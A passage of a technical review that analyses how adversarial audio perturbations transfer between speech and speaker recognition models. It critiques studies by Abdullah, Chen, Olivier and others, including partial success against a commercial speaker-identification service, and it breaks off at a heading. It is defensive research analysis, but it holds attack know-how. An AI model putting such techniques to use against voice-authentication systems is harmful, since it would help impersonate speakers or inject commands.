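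Most of the systems used i-vectors, an older statistical method that summarizes a voice as a few hundred numbers. With one such system as the surrogate, targeted transfer depended heavily on how different the victim was:

| Victim | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| i-vector system with one setting changed (five versions) | 100% |
| i-vector system with all five settings changed | 72.5% |
| i-vector system trained on other recordings | 67.5% |
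| x-vector system, which uses a neural network | 40% |
| Gaussian mixture model, another statistical method | 5% |

Chen and colleagues' changes included replacing the front end's MFCCs with a different hand-designed description of the sound and doubling the frame length. Every perturbation still transferred after either change. But the direction of transfer mattered greatly. Perturbations computed on the Gaussian mixture model worked on the original i-vector system 62% of the time, compared with 5% in the opposite direction.

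These figures make the attack look stronger than it is, partly because the perturbations were loud, with an SNR of roughly 6 to 10 dB. At 6.8 dB, a perturbation's amplitude is almost half that of the speech. Using perturbations this loud, computed on the Gaussian mixture model, Chen and colleagues got Microsoft Azure, a commercial service, to accept 26% of their recordings as the target speaker. With louder perturbations, at 2.2 dB, the figure rose to 34%. They also report a 10% success rate against Azure's speaker verification, which requires set phrases. But Azure rejected 190 of the 200 recordings as too noisy, and the 10% is one success among the remaining ten.

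The other is that there were only five speakers to choose from. In the 6.8 dB test, Azure accepted 41% of the recordings as one of the enrolled speakers, and in nearly two thirds of those cases it identified the target. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests with one surrogate, the average targeted success rate was only about one fiftieth of the average untargeted rate. With so few possible answers, a targeted attack on a speaker recognition system is not much harder than an untargeted one.

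Abdullah and colleagues argue that speaker recognition allows transfer because it has no sequence of words to get right. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with that but can't isolate the cause, since the systems also differ from DeepSpeech in size and type, and most aren't neural networks. In a closer comparison, using Abdullah and colleagues' own spoken-digit recognizers, transfer rose from 42% to 99% when the network gave one label to the whole clip instead of spelling out the word.

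Even audio classifiers that assign a single label may rely on quite different parts of the sound for the same task. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, removed as many frequencies as possible from a recording without changing one classifier's answer, then checked whether other classifiers gave that answer to what was left. For music genre, with ten possible labels, the other classifiers did so only about 26% of the time. The recordings weren't adversarial, so this figure doesn't predict a transfer rate, but it suggests that the near-perfect transfer between identical digit classifiers may not extend to models that differ more.

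### Comparing targets of similar precision

On tasks with about ten possible answers, when the network output a single label, 100% of the perturbations transferred for written digits and 99% for spoken ones. The rate was only 42% when the speech network had to spell its answer. These small tasks therefore don't support the idea that perturbations are inherently harder to transfer for audio than for images, but they do show that the form of the output matters.

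For large tasks, targeted audio attacks should be compared with targeted image attacks. The usual contrast instead uses the 80% transfer rate for untargeted ImageNet attacks, which doesn't measure how often an attack produces a chosen output such as "open the door". The targeted rate in the same experiment was 1.6%, compared with zero for DeepSpeech. The gap between images and speech is still larger than these rates suggest, because the DeepSpeech networks were near-copies of each other, which should have made transfer easier, while the ImageNet networks had different designs. A closer counterpart for images would be a targeted attack between several ResNet-50s trained on the same data with the same settings.

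The 72.5% transfer rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 is a more serious challenge, since nothing comparable happened with DeepSpeech. But an ImageNet label is a much less precise target than a sentence. Suppose, roughly, that each word of "open the door" is as hard to transfer as one ImageNet label, and that the words succeed or fail independently. At Zhao and colleagues' best rate, all three words would transfer 38% of the time (0.725³). At their average rate of 23%, they would transfer about 1% of the time, and at the 1.6% that Liu and colleagues found, about four times in a million. The words are not really independent, since one perturbation has to produce them all and a language model may help to fill in the last one. Even so, the calculation shows that a rate near zero for whole sentences is compatible with ordinary transfer rates for single labels. Olivier and colleagues tested the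 effect of precision on images directly, by choosing several of a classifier's top labels instead of one.

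## Removing one component at a time from a small recognizer

The spoken-digit results above, 42% transfer when the network spells its answer and 99% when it outputs a single label, come from an ablation study, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system at a time and measure what changes. Abdullah and colleagues presented the study, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022. If perturbations transfer more often after a component is removed, that component was presumably hindering transfer.

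### Why DeepSpeech was no use for this

Abdullah and colleagues first tried the ablation on DeepSpeech. The transfer rate was 0% whichever component they removed or changed, and an ablation can't show much about each component when the rate is that low. Suppose recurrence reduces transfer tenfold and DeepSpeech's true rate is one in a million. Without recurrence the rate would be one in 100,000, and a test with a few thousand files would still find no transfer.

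It is unclear how thorough these first tests were. The team refer to an appendix for details, but there they discuss ablating a full-size recognizer only as something they might have done. They then describe a single test on a different recognizer, wav2letter.

In *Wav2Letter*, Collobert, Puhrsch and Synnaeve (2016) built this recognizer from convolutional layers, with no recurrence. Every 20 milliseconds, it scores each letter based on just under two seconds of sound. Their best version had 23 million weights. Abdullah and colleagues trained several copies with identical settings on LibriSpeech and computed perturbations on them, none of which transferred. They don't say how many copies or perturbations they tried, so the rule of three can't give an upper limit on the true transfer rate.

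The team blame these zeros on the size of the networks and the complexity of the task. They therefore moved to a recognizer simple enough that some perturbations would transfer, though they describe it as too simple for real-world use.

### A recognizer for nine words

The small recognizer has the same stages as DeepSpeech, with convolutional, recurrent and fully connected layers between the MFCCs and the characters. It has about 250,000 weights and recognizes only the words "one" to "nine". The recordings come from Google's Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second clips, each containing a single word.

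Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies of this control version and five of each modified version. Copies of the same version shared training data, settings and random seed, so they were about as similar as an attacker's surrogate and its target could be.

They also listed 11 factors that earlier researchers, nearly all of them working on images, had linked to poor transfer. These include the number of possible labels, the number of attack steps, the surrogate's confidence, and the accuracy and complexity of the models. They say they controlled for all 11. To limit complexity, they kept the network small, used the simplest type of recurrent layer and left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They perturbed only clips that all five copies transcribed correctly and required a confidence above 0.99 on the surrogate.

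Another factor on the list is asymmetry in transfer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that untargeted perturbations computed on one image classifier, DenseNet-121, fooled another, VGG-13, 59% of the time, while those computed on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 16% of the time. Abdullah and colleagues averaged over all 20 combinations of surrogate and victim to account for this. They mention no specific step for two of the other factors, the smoothness of the gradients and the mix of frequencies in the perturbation.

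Their attack minimizes

‖δ‖² + L(f(x + δ), t)

which is the earlier formula with c set to 1 and no limit on how much any one sample can change. The only restriction is that the finished audio has to stay within the valid range, from −1 to 1. They dropped the limit because existing attacks impose it in ways that depend on the recognizer's design. Some restrict the perturbation's spectrum, for instance, which doesn't work on a network that never computes one.

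They ran each attack for 500 steps, trying to turn clips of each number into every other number, and saved a file every 50 steps. This produced 4,050 files, apparently for the control version alone. If every attack yielded all ten files, there were only 405 separate attacks, or 81 on each copy, barely more than one for each of the 72 possible changes from one of the nine numbers to another.

### Seven transfer rates

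In the table, accuracy is the average over the five copies, and agreement is presumably how often the copies gave the same answer to unperturbed inputs.

| Version of the recognizer | Accuracy | Agreement | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Flattened pictures of digits instead of sound | 93% | 92% | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 94% | 91% | 88% |
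| One label for the whole clip instead of a character per frame | not reported | not reported | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 92% | 87% | 19% |
| Four numbers per clip instead of one | 95% | 86% | 4% |

The version with a single label still computes MFCCs and has a recurrent layer, yet nearly every perturbation transferred. These two components therefore lower the transfer rate only in a network that also has to output words letter by letter.

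Spelling is more fragile because a few wrong frames can change the word. In one of Abdullah and colleagues' examples, the frames "cccaaatttt" give "cat", while "hhhaaatttt" gives "hat". Merging repeated letters corrects for a letter that lasts slightly too long, but not for a wrong letter. A network that assigns one label per clip can combine evidence from all the frames, and the target label only has to outscore eight alternatives once.

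The drop to 4% for four-number sequences is roughly what one would expect from the control. If each number transfers 42% of the time, and the four succeed or fail independently, all four transfer 3.1% of the time (0.42⁴). Abdullah and colleagues describe the drop as the effect of making the sequence longer by "just a single word", but they went from one word to four, so each extra word reduces transfer much less than their description suggests.

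This version's 95% accuracy and 86% agreement are inconsistent if both count whole sequences and agreement is measured between pairs of copies. Two recognizers that each get 95% of sequences right must agree on at least 90% of them. Perhaps the team counted accuracy by word, or counted agreement only when all five copies gave the same answer.

Increasing the vocabulary to 30 words also reduced agreement, from 92% to 87%. Abdullah and colleagues accept that this explains part of the fall in transfer but argue that a five-point drop can't explain all of it. The other rows support their argument. Copies without a recurrent layer agreed slightly less often than the control copies, yet adversarial examples transferred between them twice as well. Copies fed with pictures agreed as often as the control copies, but adversarial examples transferred less than half as well. Agreement on ordinary inputs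 therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether two networks share adversarial examples.

### Pictures played as sound

To test whether the type of input matters, Abdullah and colleagues took 128-by-128-pixel images of handwritten digits and joined the rows of each end to end. Each image became 16,384 numbers, about as many as in a second of audio. They trained the speech pipeline, including MFCCs, on these images. The transfer rate fell to 19%, and they concluded that images are harder to transfer than audio.

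A flattened picture is an odd input for a speech recognizer, though. Pixels that touch vertically in the picture end up 128 samples apart. At 16,000 samples a second, a pattern that repeats every 128 samples is a buzz at 125 Hz, about the pitch of a man's voice. A 25-millisecond frame would cover about three rows of the picture, which the MFCC computation would then summarize using filters modelled on human hearing. A 7 is recognizable mostly by how its rows line up, and this summary makes that alignment hard to detect.

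Abdullah and colleagues mention the scrambled pixels as a likely reason for the low transfer rate. If so, the result applies to images in an unsuitable format, not to images in general. Their classifiers for handwritten digits, which received the pixels in two dimensions, had a transfer rate of 100%. The same kind of input can therefore transfer very well or rather badly, depending on the network that processes it.

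### MFCCs and the number of attack steps

Abdullah and colleagues replaced the MFCCs with layers that learn their own features during training. This made the network more complex, which by itself should have reduced transfer, but transfer rose from 42% to 60%. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) reports a similar pattern for classifiers of everyday sounds. Adversarial examples transferred less often between classifiers that used MFCCs than between those that used spectrograms or wavelets, another way of splitting a sound into its components.

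Without MFCCs, the transfer rate fell as the attack ran longer, from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500. In the control, it stayed the same over that range. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the extra steps adapt the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share. They infer that MFCCs discard fine detail in the sound, which leads the network to learn smoother decision boundaries that make it more robust to perturbations computed on another copy.

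The fall may also have occurred because the attack made the perturbations quieter, and quieter perturbations should transfer less often. Every saved file already had a confidence above 0.99, so if L is the usual log loss, it was below about 0.01 (−log(0.99) ≈ 0.01). A perturbation with a typical amplitude of 0.01 over 16,000 samples has an energy ‖δ‖² of 1.6, so the attack could then lower the total mainly by making the perturbation quieter. Knowing how loud the files were after 50 and 500 steps would help to decide between the two explanations, but Abdullah and colleagues don't report this. Loudness alone wouldn't explain why the control showed no such fall, unless its perturbations shrank more slowly.

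The argument about smoothness has a gap too. Wu and colleagues found that perturbations transfer worse when the surrogate's loss is locally jagged, and that averaging its gradient over nearby inputs improves transfer. Smoother networks should therefore make better surrogates, even if they are also harder to fool as victims. In the ablation, the surrogate and the victim either both had MFCCs or both lacked them. Smoothing would therefore raise the transfer rate by improving the surrogate and lower it by making the victim harder to fool, and Abdullah and colleagues don't explain why the effect on the victim should be larger. It would have been informative to compute perturbations on copies with MFCCs and try them on copies without, and vice versa.

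### What else changed with each component

An ablation of a neural network always changes more than one thing, because the network has to be retrained and the new component has properties of its own. Abdullah and colleagues replaced the recurrent layer with a convolutional layer that kept the number of weights about the same. This was a sensible precaution, but the number of weights is only a rough measure of complexity. A recurrent layer applies the same weights at every time step, so information from the beginning of a one-second clip may pass through dozens of steps before it affects the last letter. In that sense, a recurrent layer is much deeper than a convolutional layer with the same number of weights.

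Depth affects transfer between image classifiers. Wu and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on networks that classify handwritten digits. Perturbations from a network with no hidden layers fooled the other networks 63 to 64% of the time, compared with 29 to 31% for perturbations from a network with eight hidden layers. The increase from 42% to 88% could therefore reflect a general effect of depth rather than something specific to how recurrent layers process speech.

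Loudness is a bigger problem because it affects every row of the table. Abdullah and colleagues matched the perturbations by the surrogate's confidence, not by size. If one version is harder to fool, the attack needs a louder perturbation to push the surrogate's confidence above 0.99, and the extra loudness also affects the victim. They report no SNR for any version, so some of the differences in transfer rate may come from differences in loudness.

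Because the perturbation had no limit, some of the altered clips might sound like the target. If a listener would hear the altered "one" as "seven", any competent recognizer should output "seven", and the clip would hardly count as adversarial. Abdullah and colleagues don't report a listening test. This concern applies mostly to the high transfer rates, including the 99% for single labels.

The ablation used the same attack throughout, which is right for comparing recognizers but leaves open whether another attack would have produced different rates. Chen and colleagues, who reported some success with gradient-based transfer in 2021, argue that the robustness of the perturbation may matter more than the similarity of the two models. In their view, earlier attempts with DeepSpeech may have failed because the perturbations were too specific to the surrogate. The generic attack in the ablation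 did nothing to prevent that, such as adding random noise during the computation.

Changing one component at a time also can't show how the components interact. Six factors with two settings each give 64 possible recognizers, and the team tested seven. The single-label result suggests that the untested combinations matter. Removing recurrence added 46 percentage points in a network that outputs characters, but could have added at most one in a network that outputs a single label.

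### How large is the margin of error?

Abdullah and colleagues used only five copies of each version, and they report the average transfer rate for each version without confidence intervals or the variation between copies. It is therefore hard to say how far from 42% the average for another five control copies might have been.

The choice of clips may add more uncertainty. If the team used the same 81 combinations of clip and target on every copy, the 42% is based on 81 roughly independent trials and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The difference between 42% and 60% would have a margin of about 15 points, so the effect of MFCCs could range from slight to very large. The effects of recurrence, output type and sequence length are far too large to be due to sampling error. This calculation assumes the worst case for the choice of clips, but it leaves out any differences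 between copies.

### The same change in a full-size recognizer

Removing recurrence from the small recognizer had the second-largest effect, after switching to a single label. Collobert and colleagues' wav2letter has no recurrence either, but its transfer rate was still zero. It is about 90 times as large as the small recognizer and has to spell sentences of up to about 20 words instead of a single number. It may also have used MFCCs, since the original version got its best results with them, but Abdullah and colleagues don't say which front end they chose.

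The paper presents the zero transfer rate as proof that size and output complexity hide the effect of recurrence. But the result is equally consistent with recurrence having no effect in large recognizers. The test shows only that removing recurrence is not enough to make whole sentences transfer.

The team counted only complete successes. They might have avoided the problem with a more sensitive measure, such as how much each perturbation lowered the victim's loss on the target sentence. A larger drop in wav2letter than in DeepSpeech would have been some evidence that recurrence also matters at full size, although the two recognizers differ in other ways.

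It is also unclear which feature of the full-size recognizers causes the zeros. Abdullah and colleagues attribute them to both the number of weights and the complexity of the output, but they never varied the number of weights on its own. They could have done so by training a large network on the nine numbers or a small one on sentences. The step from 250,000 weights to many millions is therefore the biggest untested part of their explanation.

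### Accuracy and the prediction for real recognizers

Abdullah and colleagues list five factors that protect a recognizer from transferred attacks: MFCCs, recurrence, sequence output, a large vocabulary and long sequences. They claim that these factors also make recognizers more accurate. They argue that developers will therefore keep using them, and that real recognizers will probably remain robust to targeted perturbations computed on a surrogate.

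Their own accuracy figures don't support this. Accuracy was 95% both with and without MFCCs, and 95% with recurrence versus 94% without. They also say at the start of the experiments that the changes do not affect accuracy. However, recognizing nine words may be too easy a task to show a difference. On LibriSpeech, Collobert and colleagues got a word error rate of 7.2% with MFCCs, 9.4% with spectrograms and 10.1% with the raw waveform, though they thought the gap might vanish with more training data. The recognizer Collobert and colleagues built had no recurrence, and on clean speech it was slightly more accurate than the original Deep Speech and slightly less accurate than Deep Speech 2, which had 12 times as much training data.

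The other three factors don't make a recognizer more accurate. Increasing the vocabulary from nine words to 30 reduced accuracy from 95% to 92%. But Abdullah and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose recognizer needs a large vocabulary and has to output long sequences because people say many different things. This is a better argument than the one about accuracy because developers can't replace these features with something newer.

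Recognizers can work without MFCCs and recurrence, and by 2022 many did. wav2vec 2.0, published in 2020, uses neither. Whisper, released in late 2022, uses a Transformer and a log-mel spectrogram (the strength of the sound in frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch). For recognizers like these, the prediction of poor transfer depends entirely on the form and length of the output. Those don't always prevent transfer. Olivier and colleagues, including Abdullah himself, found that targeted sentences can transfer between recognizers with self-supervised pretraining.

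*The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), the survey in which Abdullah and his earlier co-authors reported the DeepSpeech failures, had already allowed for a similar exception. They suspected that the CommanderSong files worked on iFlytek because the company was using an adapted version of the same Kaldi model. They suggested that further training might barely change a network's decision boundaries, so perturbations could transfer between a pretrained model and models trained further from it. The ablation didn't test this, since every copy was trained from scratch.

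Based on this prediction, Abdullah and colleagues also recommend that speaker recognition systems check what was said as well as who said it. An attacker's perturbation would then fail at the speech recognizer, before the system tried to identify the voice. This defense depends on how well the recognizer resists transferred attacks, and their evidence for that resistance comes from networks of the DeepSpeech and wav2letter type and from a recognizer for nine words. Researchers still cite the study for the general claim that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognizers. One example is *Hearing the Unspoken*, a 2026 paper on untargeted attacks.

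## The length and precision of the target sentence

Targeting four numbers instead of one reduced transfer more than any other change to the small recognizer, from 42% to 4%. Olivier and colleagues argue that, in general, the more precise the output an attacker wants, the less likely the perturbation is to transfer, even if it works almost perfectly on the surrogate. This rule would explain the drop. They call an attack "very targeted" if its target is a whole sentence and "mildly targeted" if its target is one of ten labels.

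Olivier and colleagues start their argument from the number of possible outputs. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, can give only ten answers. English has 170,000 words by their count, so a recognizer could output 170,000⁵, or about 10²⁶, different sequences of five words, and the attacker wants exactly one of them. Every word has to come out right on a victim whose weights differ from the surrogate's. If each part of the target has some chance of failing, the chance of getting the whole sentence right shrinks as the target gets longer.

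The difficulty of a target sentence depends less on how many other outputs are possible than on how much of the output the perturbation has to change. "Mary belittled a lamb" is one of about 10²¹ four-word sequences, which makes it a far more precise target than any image label. Yet in Abdullah and colleagues' DeepSpeech experiment, runner-up transcriptions like this one, which the recognizer was already close to producing, transferred up to 40% of the time.

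### Multiplying the words

The simplest model extends the earlier estimate for "open the door" to any number of words. If each word comes out right on the victim with the same probability q, whatever happens to the others, a target of n words transfers with probability

P = qⁿ

Neither team uses this formula, so the figures in this table are arithmetic, not measurements:

| Chance per word (q) | 3 words | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
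|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 42% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.02% | below 0.001% |
| 18% | 0.6% | 0.02% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Abdullah and colleagues give the average length of an English sentence as about 15 words. At that length, lowering q from 98% to 90% cuts the transfer rate from about three in four to one in five, and at 42% almost nothing transfers.

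Length matters much less on the surrogate. *FAAG* (2022), which presents a faster way to compute targeted perturbations, compared target phrases of different lengths on 100 recordings and found that length did not determine the success rate or the loudness of the perturbation. This is probably because an attacker who has the surrogate's weights can see which words are still wrong and keep adjusting the audio until they are right. The attacker does not make these corrections for the victim, so each word there depends on how well the changes transfer.

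The close match for four-number sequences, 3.1% predicted against 4% measured, is only one comparison, and an imprecise one. True rates from 1% to 8% would correspond to values of q from 0.32 to 0.53. The networks for single numbers and for sequences were also trained separately, so q may have differed between them. But the result does rule out the opposite extreme, in which a perturbation transfers either completely or not at all, because about 42% of the four-number targets would then have transferred too.

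The formula also gives a rough upper limit on the single-word probability q from the DeepSpeech failures. None of the 98 clips with the target "open the door" transferred. By the rule of three, the true rate for this target is probably below about 3%, so q is probably below about 31% (0.31³ ≈ 0.03). If q were 0.42, as in the nine-word case, about seven clips would be expected to transfer. With q = 0.18, the expected number is about 0.6, so zero successes would be unsurprising.

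### Where independence fails

The words of a real target are not independent, for several reasons that push in different directions.

A single perturbation has to produce every word in the target sentence. If it is unusually loud, or the clip is unusually easy to attack, every word is more likely to transfer. Successful words therefore cluster in a few clips, and whole sentences transfer more often than qⁿ, the rate expected if each of n words transferred independently with probability q.

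A language model has a similar effect, because it can use the words that already match the target to correct the others. Olivier and colleagues found that adding a language model that scores short runs of words raised word-level targeted success by 9 to 17 percentage points on six victim recognizers with self-supervised pretraining. Their targets were ordinary English sentences from audiobooks, which a language model scores higher than garbled versions of the same sentences. It would presumably help less with a target like "a green thank saint frenzier".

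For the same average word transfer rate, however, a target sentence is less likely to transfer when some of its words are harder than others. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) reports that some speech sounds are harder than others to shift to the sound the attacker wants, and that the hard ones differ between recognizers. Suppose the three words of a target transfer 90%, 90% and 10% of the time. If each word transferred at the average rate of 63%, the whole target would transfer 25% of the time. Multiplying the actual rates gives 8%, because the whole target can't transfer more often than its hardest word.

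The value of q may also fall as the target gets longer, since more words have to share the same stretch of audio. Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) reported evidence for this in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*. They looked for a single four-second noise that could be played before any recording to make a recognizer output a fixed text. They computed the noise on one set of recordings and tested it on others, so it had to work in conditions it wasn't tuned for, but they used the same recognizer throughout and so didn't test transfer between models.

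The recognizer was an encoder-decoder, and the two test sets together held more than 5,000 recordings. The success rates, which require the exact text, were:

| Target | Words | Success on the two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | 2 | 99.9% and 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 96% and 92% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 67% and 72% |
| The same, with "that is the question" | 10 | 1.6% and 2.0% |
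| A sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% and 0% |

The success rate falls faster with length than a constant q predicts. A rate of 67 to 72% for six words implies a q of about 94%, so ten words should succeed more than half the time, but the measured rate was about 2%. The likely reason is that the audio is too short. Lu and colleagues noticed that the noise contained sounds resembling the target, and at a normal speaking pace ten words barely fit into four seconds and twenty-six don't fit at all. The difference between "thank you" and "carpe diem" shows that familiarity matters as well as length.

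The length of the recording may also affect transfer between recognizers. Chen and colleagues used two-second recordings in their transfer tests because these gave better results than other lengths. They suspect that the reason is how each recognizer assigns letters to frames, but they left this for others to study. The number of words in a target is not enough to predict how well it will transfer.

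### Choosing a photograph's runner-up labels

If precision hinders transfer, it should do so for images too. Olivier and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with attacks that specify a classifier's top k labels in order. An ordinary targeted attack (k = 1) on a picture of an airplane might aim to make "car" the most likely label. With k = 3, it might aim for "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. With k = 10, it specifies the order of all ten classes.

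For each of 256 pictures, they drew k classes at random and gave them random probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.17, 0.55 and 0.28 for k = 3. All other classes got zero. They then adjusted the picture for k × 1,000 steps to bring the surrogate's probabilities as close as possible to these targets. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the victim a ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family. They repeated the test three times for each k from 1 to 10 and averaged the results.

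With one specified class, the transfer rate was above 30%. As k increased, it fell close to 10%, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%. Olivier and colleagues conclude that very targeted attacks on images do not transfer.

The scoring matters for interpreting this result. A perturbation did not have to get all k classes right to earn credit. Its score was the share of the k ranks that held the intended class:

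score = (number of ranks with the intended class) / k

If "car" and "bird" are in the right places but "frog" isn't, the score is 67%. A victim model unaffected by the perturbation would still put the intended class in a given rank one time in ten, so the chance score is 10% at every k.

The fall from 30% to 10% therefore means that each rank became harder to transfer as the attacker specified more ranks, not that small failures multiplied. If each rank had kept its 30% chance of success, the average would have stayed at 30% however many ranks the attacker specified. In the simple model, q fell, much as it seems to have done in Lu and colleagues' test. The rates would have been far lower if Olivier and colleagues had required all the ranks to match, since there are 720 possible orders for k = 3 and about 3.6 million for k = 10.

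Raising k adds ranks, but it also narrows the margins between classes. When k is 1, the target gives one class all of the probability. When k classes share it at random, the most likely class leads the second by 1/k on average, which is 50 percentage points for k = 2 and only 10 for k = 10. The gap between the two least likely of ten classes averages about one point, and a small difference between two networks can easily reverse the order of classes this close. The attack also ran ten times as long for k = 10 as for k = 1, which may have fitted the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. So the test shows that a more precise target transfers worse, but the cause could be the number of ranks, the narrower margins or the longer attacks.

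The size of the perturbations is also unclear. The main text limits the change to each value in the picture to 0.03, while the appendix limits the perturbation's total length to 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the first limit would allow a total length of up to 1.66, more than three times the second. The discrepancy probably affects the 30% figure more than the comparison between values of k, provided that the limit was the same throughout.

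### Adding the word "But"

For speech, Olivier and colleagues ran the reverse test by making the target less precise. Their target was the original transcript with "But" in front of it, so "the door is open" would become "but the door is open". They counted an attack as successful if the victim model's output began with "But", whatever came after it.

The experiment used five small Conformers, a type of recognizer that adds convolutional layers to a Transformer. All five had the same design and were trained with CTC loss on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech, but with different random seeds. The test clips were the first 100 in a LibriSpeech test set, minus the seven that already began with "But". The perturbations had an SNR of about 30 dB.

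The perturbations worked 96 to 100% of the time on the recognizer used to compute them, but only 18% of the time on average on the other four. The rates for the 20 pairs of surrogate and victim ranged from 11 to 28%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. With 93 clips per pair, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points, so there may be little real difference between the pairs.

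Olivier and colleagues contrast the 18% with the 0% that Abdullah and colleagues found for full sentences on DeepSpeech. The two results differ in recognizer and attack as well as target. It would have been better to try full sentences on the same five Conformers, but they don't report doing so. Their paper also includes a closer comparison, between two wav2vec 2.0 networks of different sizes that they trained without pretraining. Attacks with full-sentence targets computed on either network had a word-level success rate of 0% on the other. But these networks were far larger than the Conformers, so the target still isn't the only difference.

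"But" is probably easier to transfer than most words. Seven of the 100 clips began with it before the attack, so the recognizers had been trained on many sentences that start this way. It is also short and may fit into the brief silence before the speaker begins, whereas a word in the middle of a sentence has to replace something the speaker says. The 18% may therefore be too high an estimate of q for a typical word, although even at that rate a five-word target would transfer only about twice in 10,000 attempts.

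Random noise is unlikely to make a recognizer start a sentence with "But" very often, though Olivier and colleagues don't report how often it does. If the rate is close to zero, their result is good evidence that part of a targeted perturbation's effect can transfer between recognizers trained from scratch. The exact-match tests on DeepSpeech could not detect partial transfer.

### Why any mistake is easier to transfer

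An untargeted attack needs no particular word to appear. Let r be the chance that the victim gets a given word wrong because of the perturbation, again independently of the other words. The chance of at least one mistake in n words is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each word in a ten-word sentence independently has a 20% chance of being transcribed wrongly, the chance of at least one error is 89%. If each word instead had a 20% chance of becoming the word the attacker chose, all ten would do so about once in ten million attempts. Longer sentences therefore make targeted attacks harder, but they make untargeted attacks easier if a single mistake counts as success.

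Researchers usually require an untargeted attack to cause more than one mistake, but the threshold can still be low. *Hearing the Unspoken* counts an attack as successful if the WER rises by at least ten percentage points, which takes only one extra wrong word in a ten-word sentence. By this standard, its attack succeeded on 95 to 98% of recordings in one test set, whether the sentences were short or long. A transcript can also have a high WER and still contain much of the original text, since extra words count as errors. In one untargeted example from Lu and colleagues, the recognizer added a string of nonsense but still correctly transcribed "anything else he said" at the end.

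The clearest comparison uses the same recordings for both measures. Olivier and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on pretrained recognizers and played the results to four recognizers that had no self-supervised pretraining:

| Victim | Untargeted success | Targeted success, word level |
|---|---|---|
| M-CTC | 76% | 7.5% |
| Speech2Text | 63% | 7.3% |
| CRDNN from SpeechBrain | 86% | 5.9% |
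| Transformer from SpeechBrain | 91% | 6.5% |

The untargeted figures are word error rates (WERs), so they include mistakes the recognizers would have made anyway. Those mistakes are a sizeable part of the total for M-CTC, whose WER on clean speech was 22%, but the other three recognizers had clean-speech WERs of at most 3.5%. The perturbations clearly disrupted these three without steering them towards the target. When Olivier and colleagues made the perturbations louder, at about 22 dB, targeted success fell to between 1.2 and 3.5%. This suggests many of the matches at 30 dB were accidental, involving common words such as "the" or "you".

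Mistakes transfer partly because models trained for the same task have to separate the same classes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a perturbation that depends only on the data: the difference between the average inputs of two classes. If the perturbation is large enough, it fools any model whose decision depends strongly on that difference. The paper also constructs a task on which perturbations do not transfer between two simple kinds of model, so shared mistakes, though common, are not inevitable.

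An adversarial example may fool two models but get a different wrong label from each. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measured how often this happens with images. They computed targeted perturbations for 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on a ResNet-18 and tried them on VGG-16, a network of a different design. Of the 4,586 pictures that fooled the ResNet, 676 also fooled VGG-16. VGG-16 gave 426 of these the same wrong label as the ResNet and 250 a different one.

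If VGG-16 had chosen its wrong labels at random, only about 75 would have matched. So the perturbations did push it towards the same class, but in more than a third of the successful cases it chose a different class. The agreement was much worse on photographs of 100 aircraft models, where VGG-16 repeated the ResNet's mistake in only about 6 to 10% of the cases where a targeted perturbation fooled it. The larger number of classes and the resemblance between aircraft are likely reasons.

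With untargeted perturbations, the two networks gave the same wrong aircraft much more often. An untargeted attack usually ends at a wrong answer that the surrogate was already close to giving, and the victim tends to assign that answer a fairly high probability too. The runner-up transcriptions for DeepSpeech had much the same advantage. An arbitrary target lacks it because neither model gave that target much probability before the attack.

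As Waseda and colleagues increased the perturbation's size, both networks gave the same wrong label to more pictures, but the share of pictures that received different wrong labels stayed about the same or rose. Even two networks with the same design and starting weights made different mistakes on about 20% of the pictures in a single-step targeted attack on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

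Waseda and colleagues attribute this to features that help a network classify pictures but that people don't notice. A perturbed picture of a cat may contain faint patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs. Whether a network labels the picture "dog" or "frog" depends on which patterns it relies on more.

To test this, they made pictures that a ResNet-18 assigned to one randomly chosen class and VGG-16 to another, which worked more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10. They then trained new networks on these pictures, using only the wrong labels, and tested them on ordinary photographs. If the perturbations had contained no real features of the wrong classes, the new networks would have been right about 10% of the time. Those trained with the ResNet's labels were right 51 to 54% of the time. With VGG-16's labels, one network reached 71%, but the other reached only 10.2%. Waseda and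 colleagues describe all the results as better than chance, which is hard to accept for the 10.2%. In a similar test with two ResNet-18s that had the same starting weights, the new networks scored 50 to 59% with either set of labels.

Olivier and colleagues apply the same idea to sentences. Each additional requirement makes the target depend on more features, so the victim must use more features in the same way as the surrogate for the attack to transfer. They call this shared use feature overlap. The need for more overlap would explain why each rank became harder to transfer in their CIFAR-10 test, which multiplication alone does not explain. But they did not measure how much any two recognizers overlap, so this remains a hypothesis for speech.

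### Long sentences that do transfer

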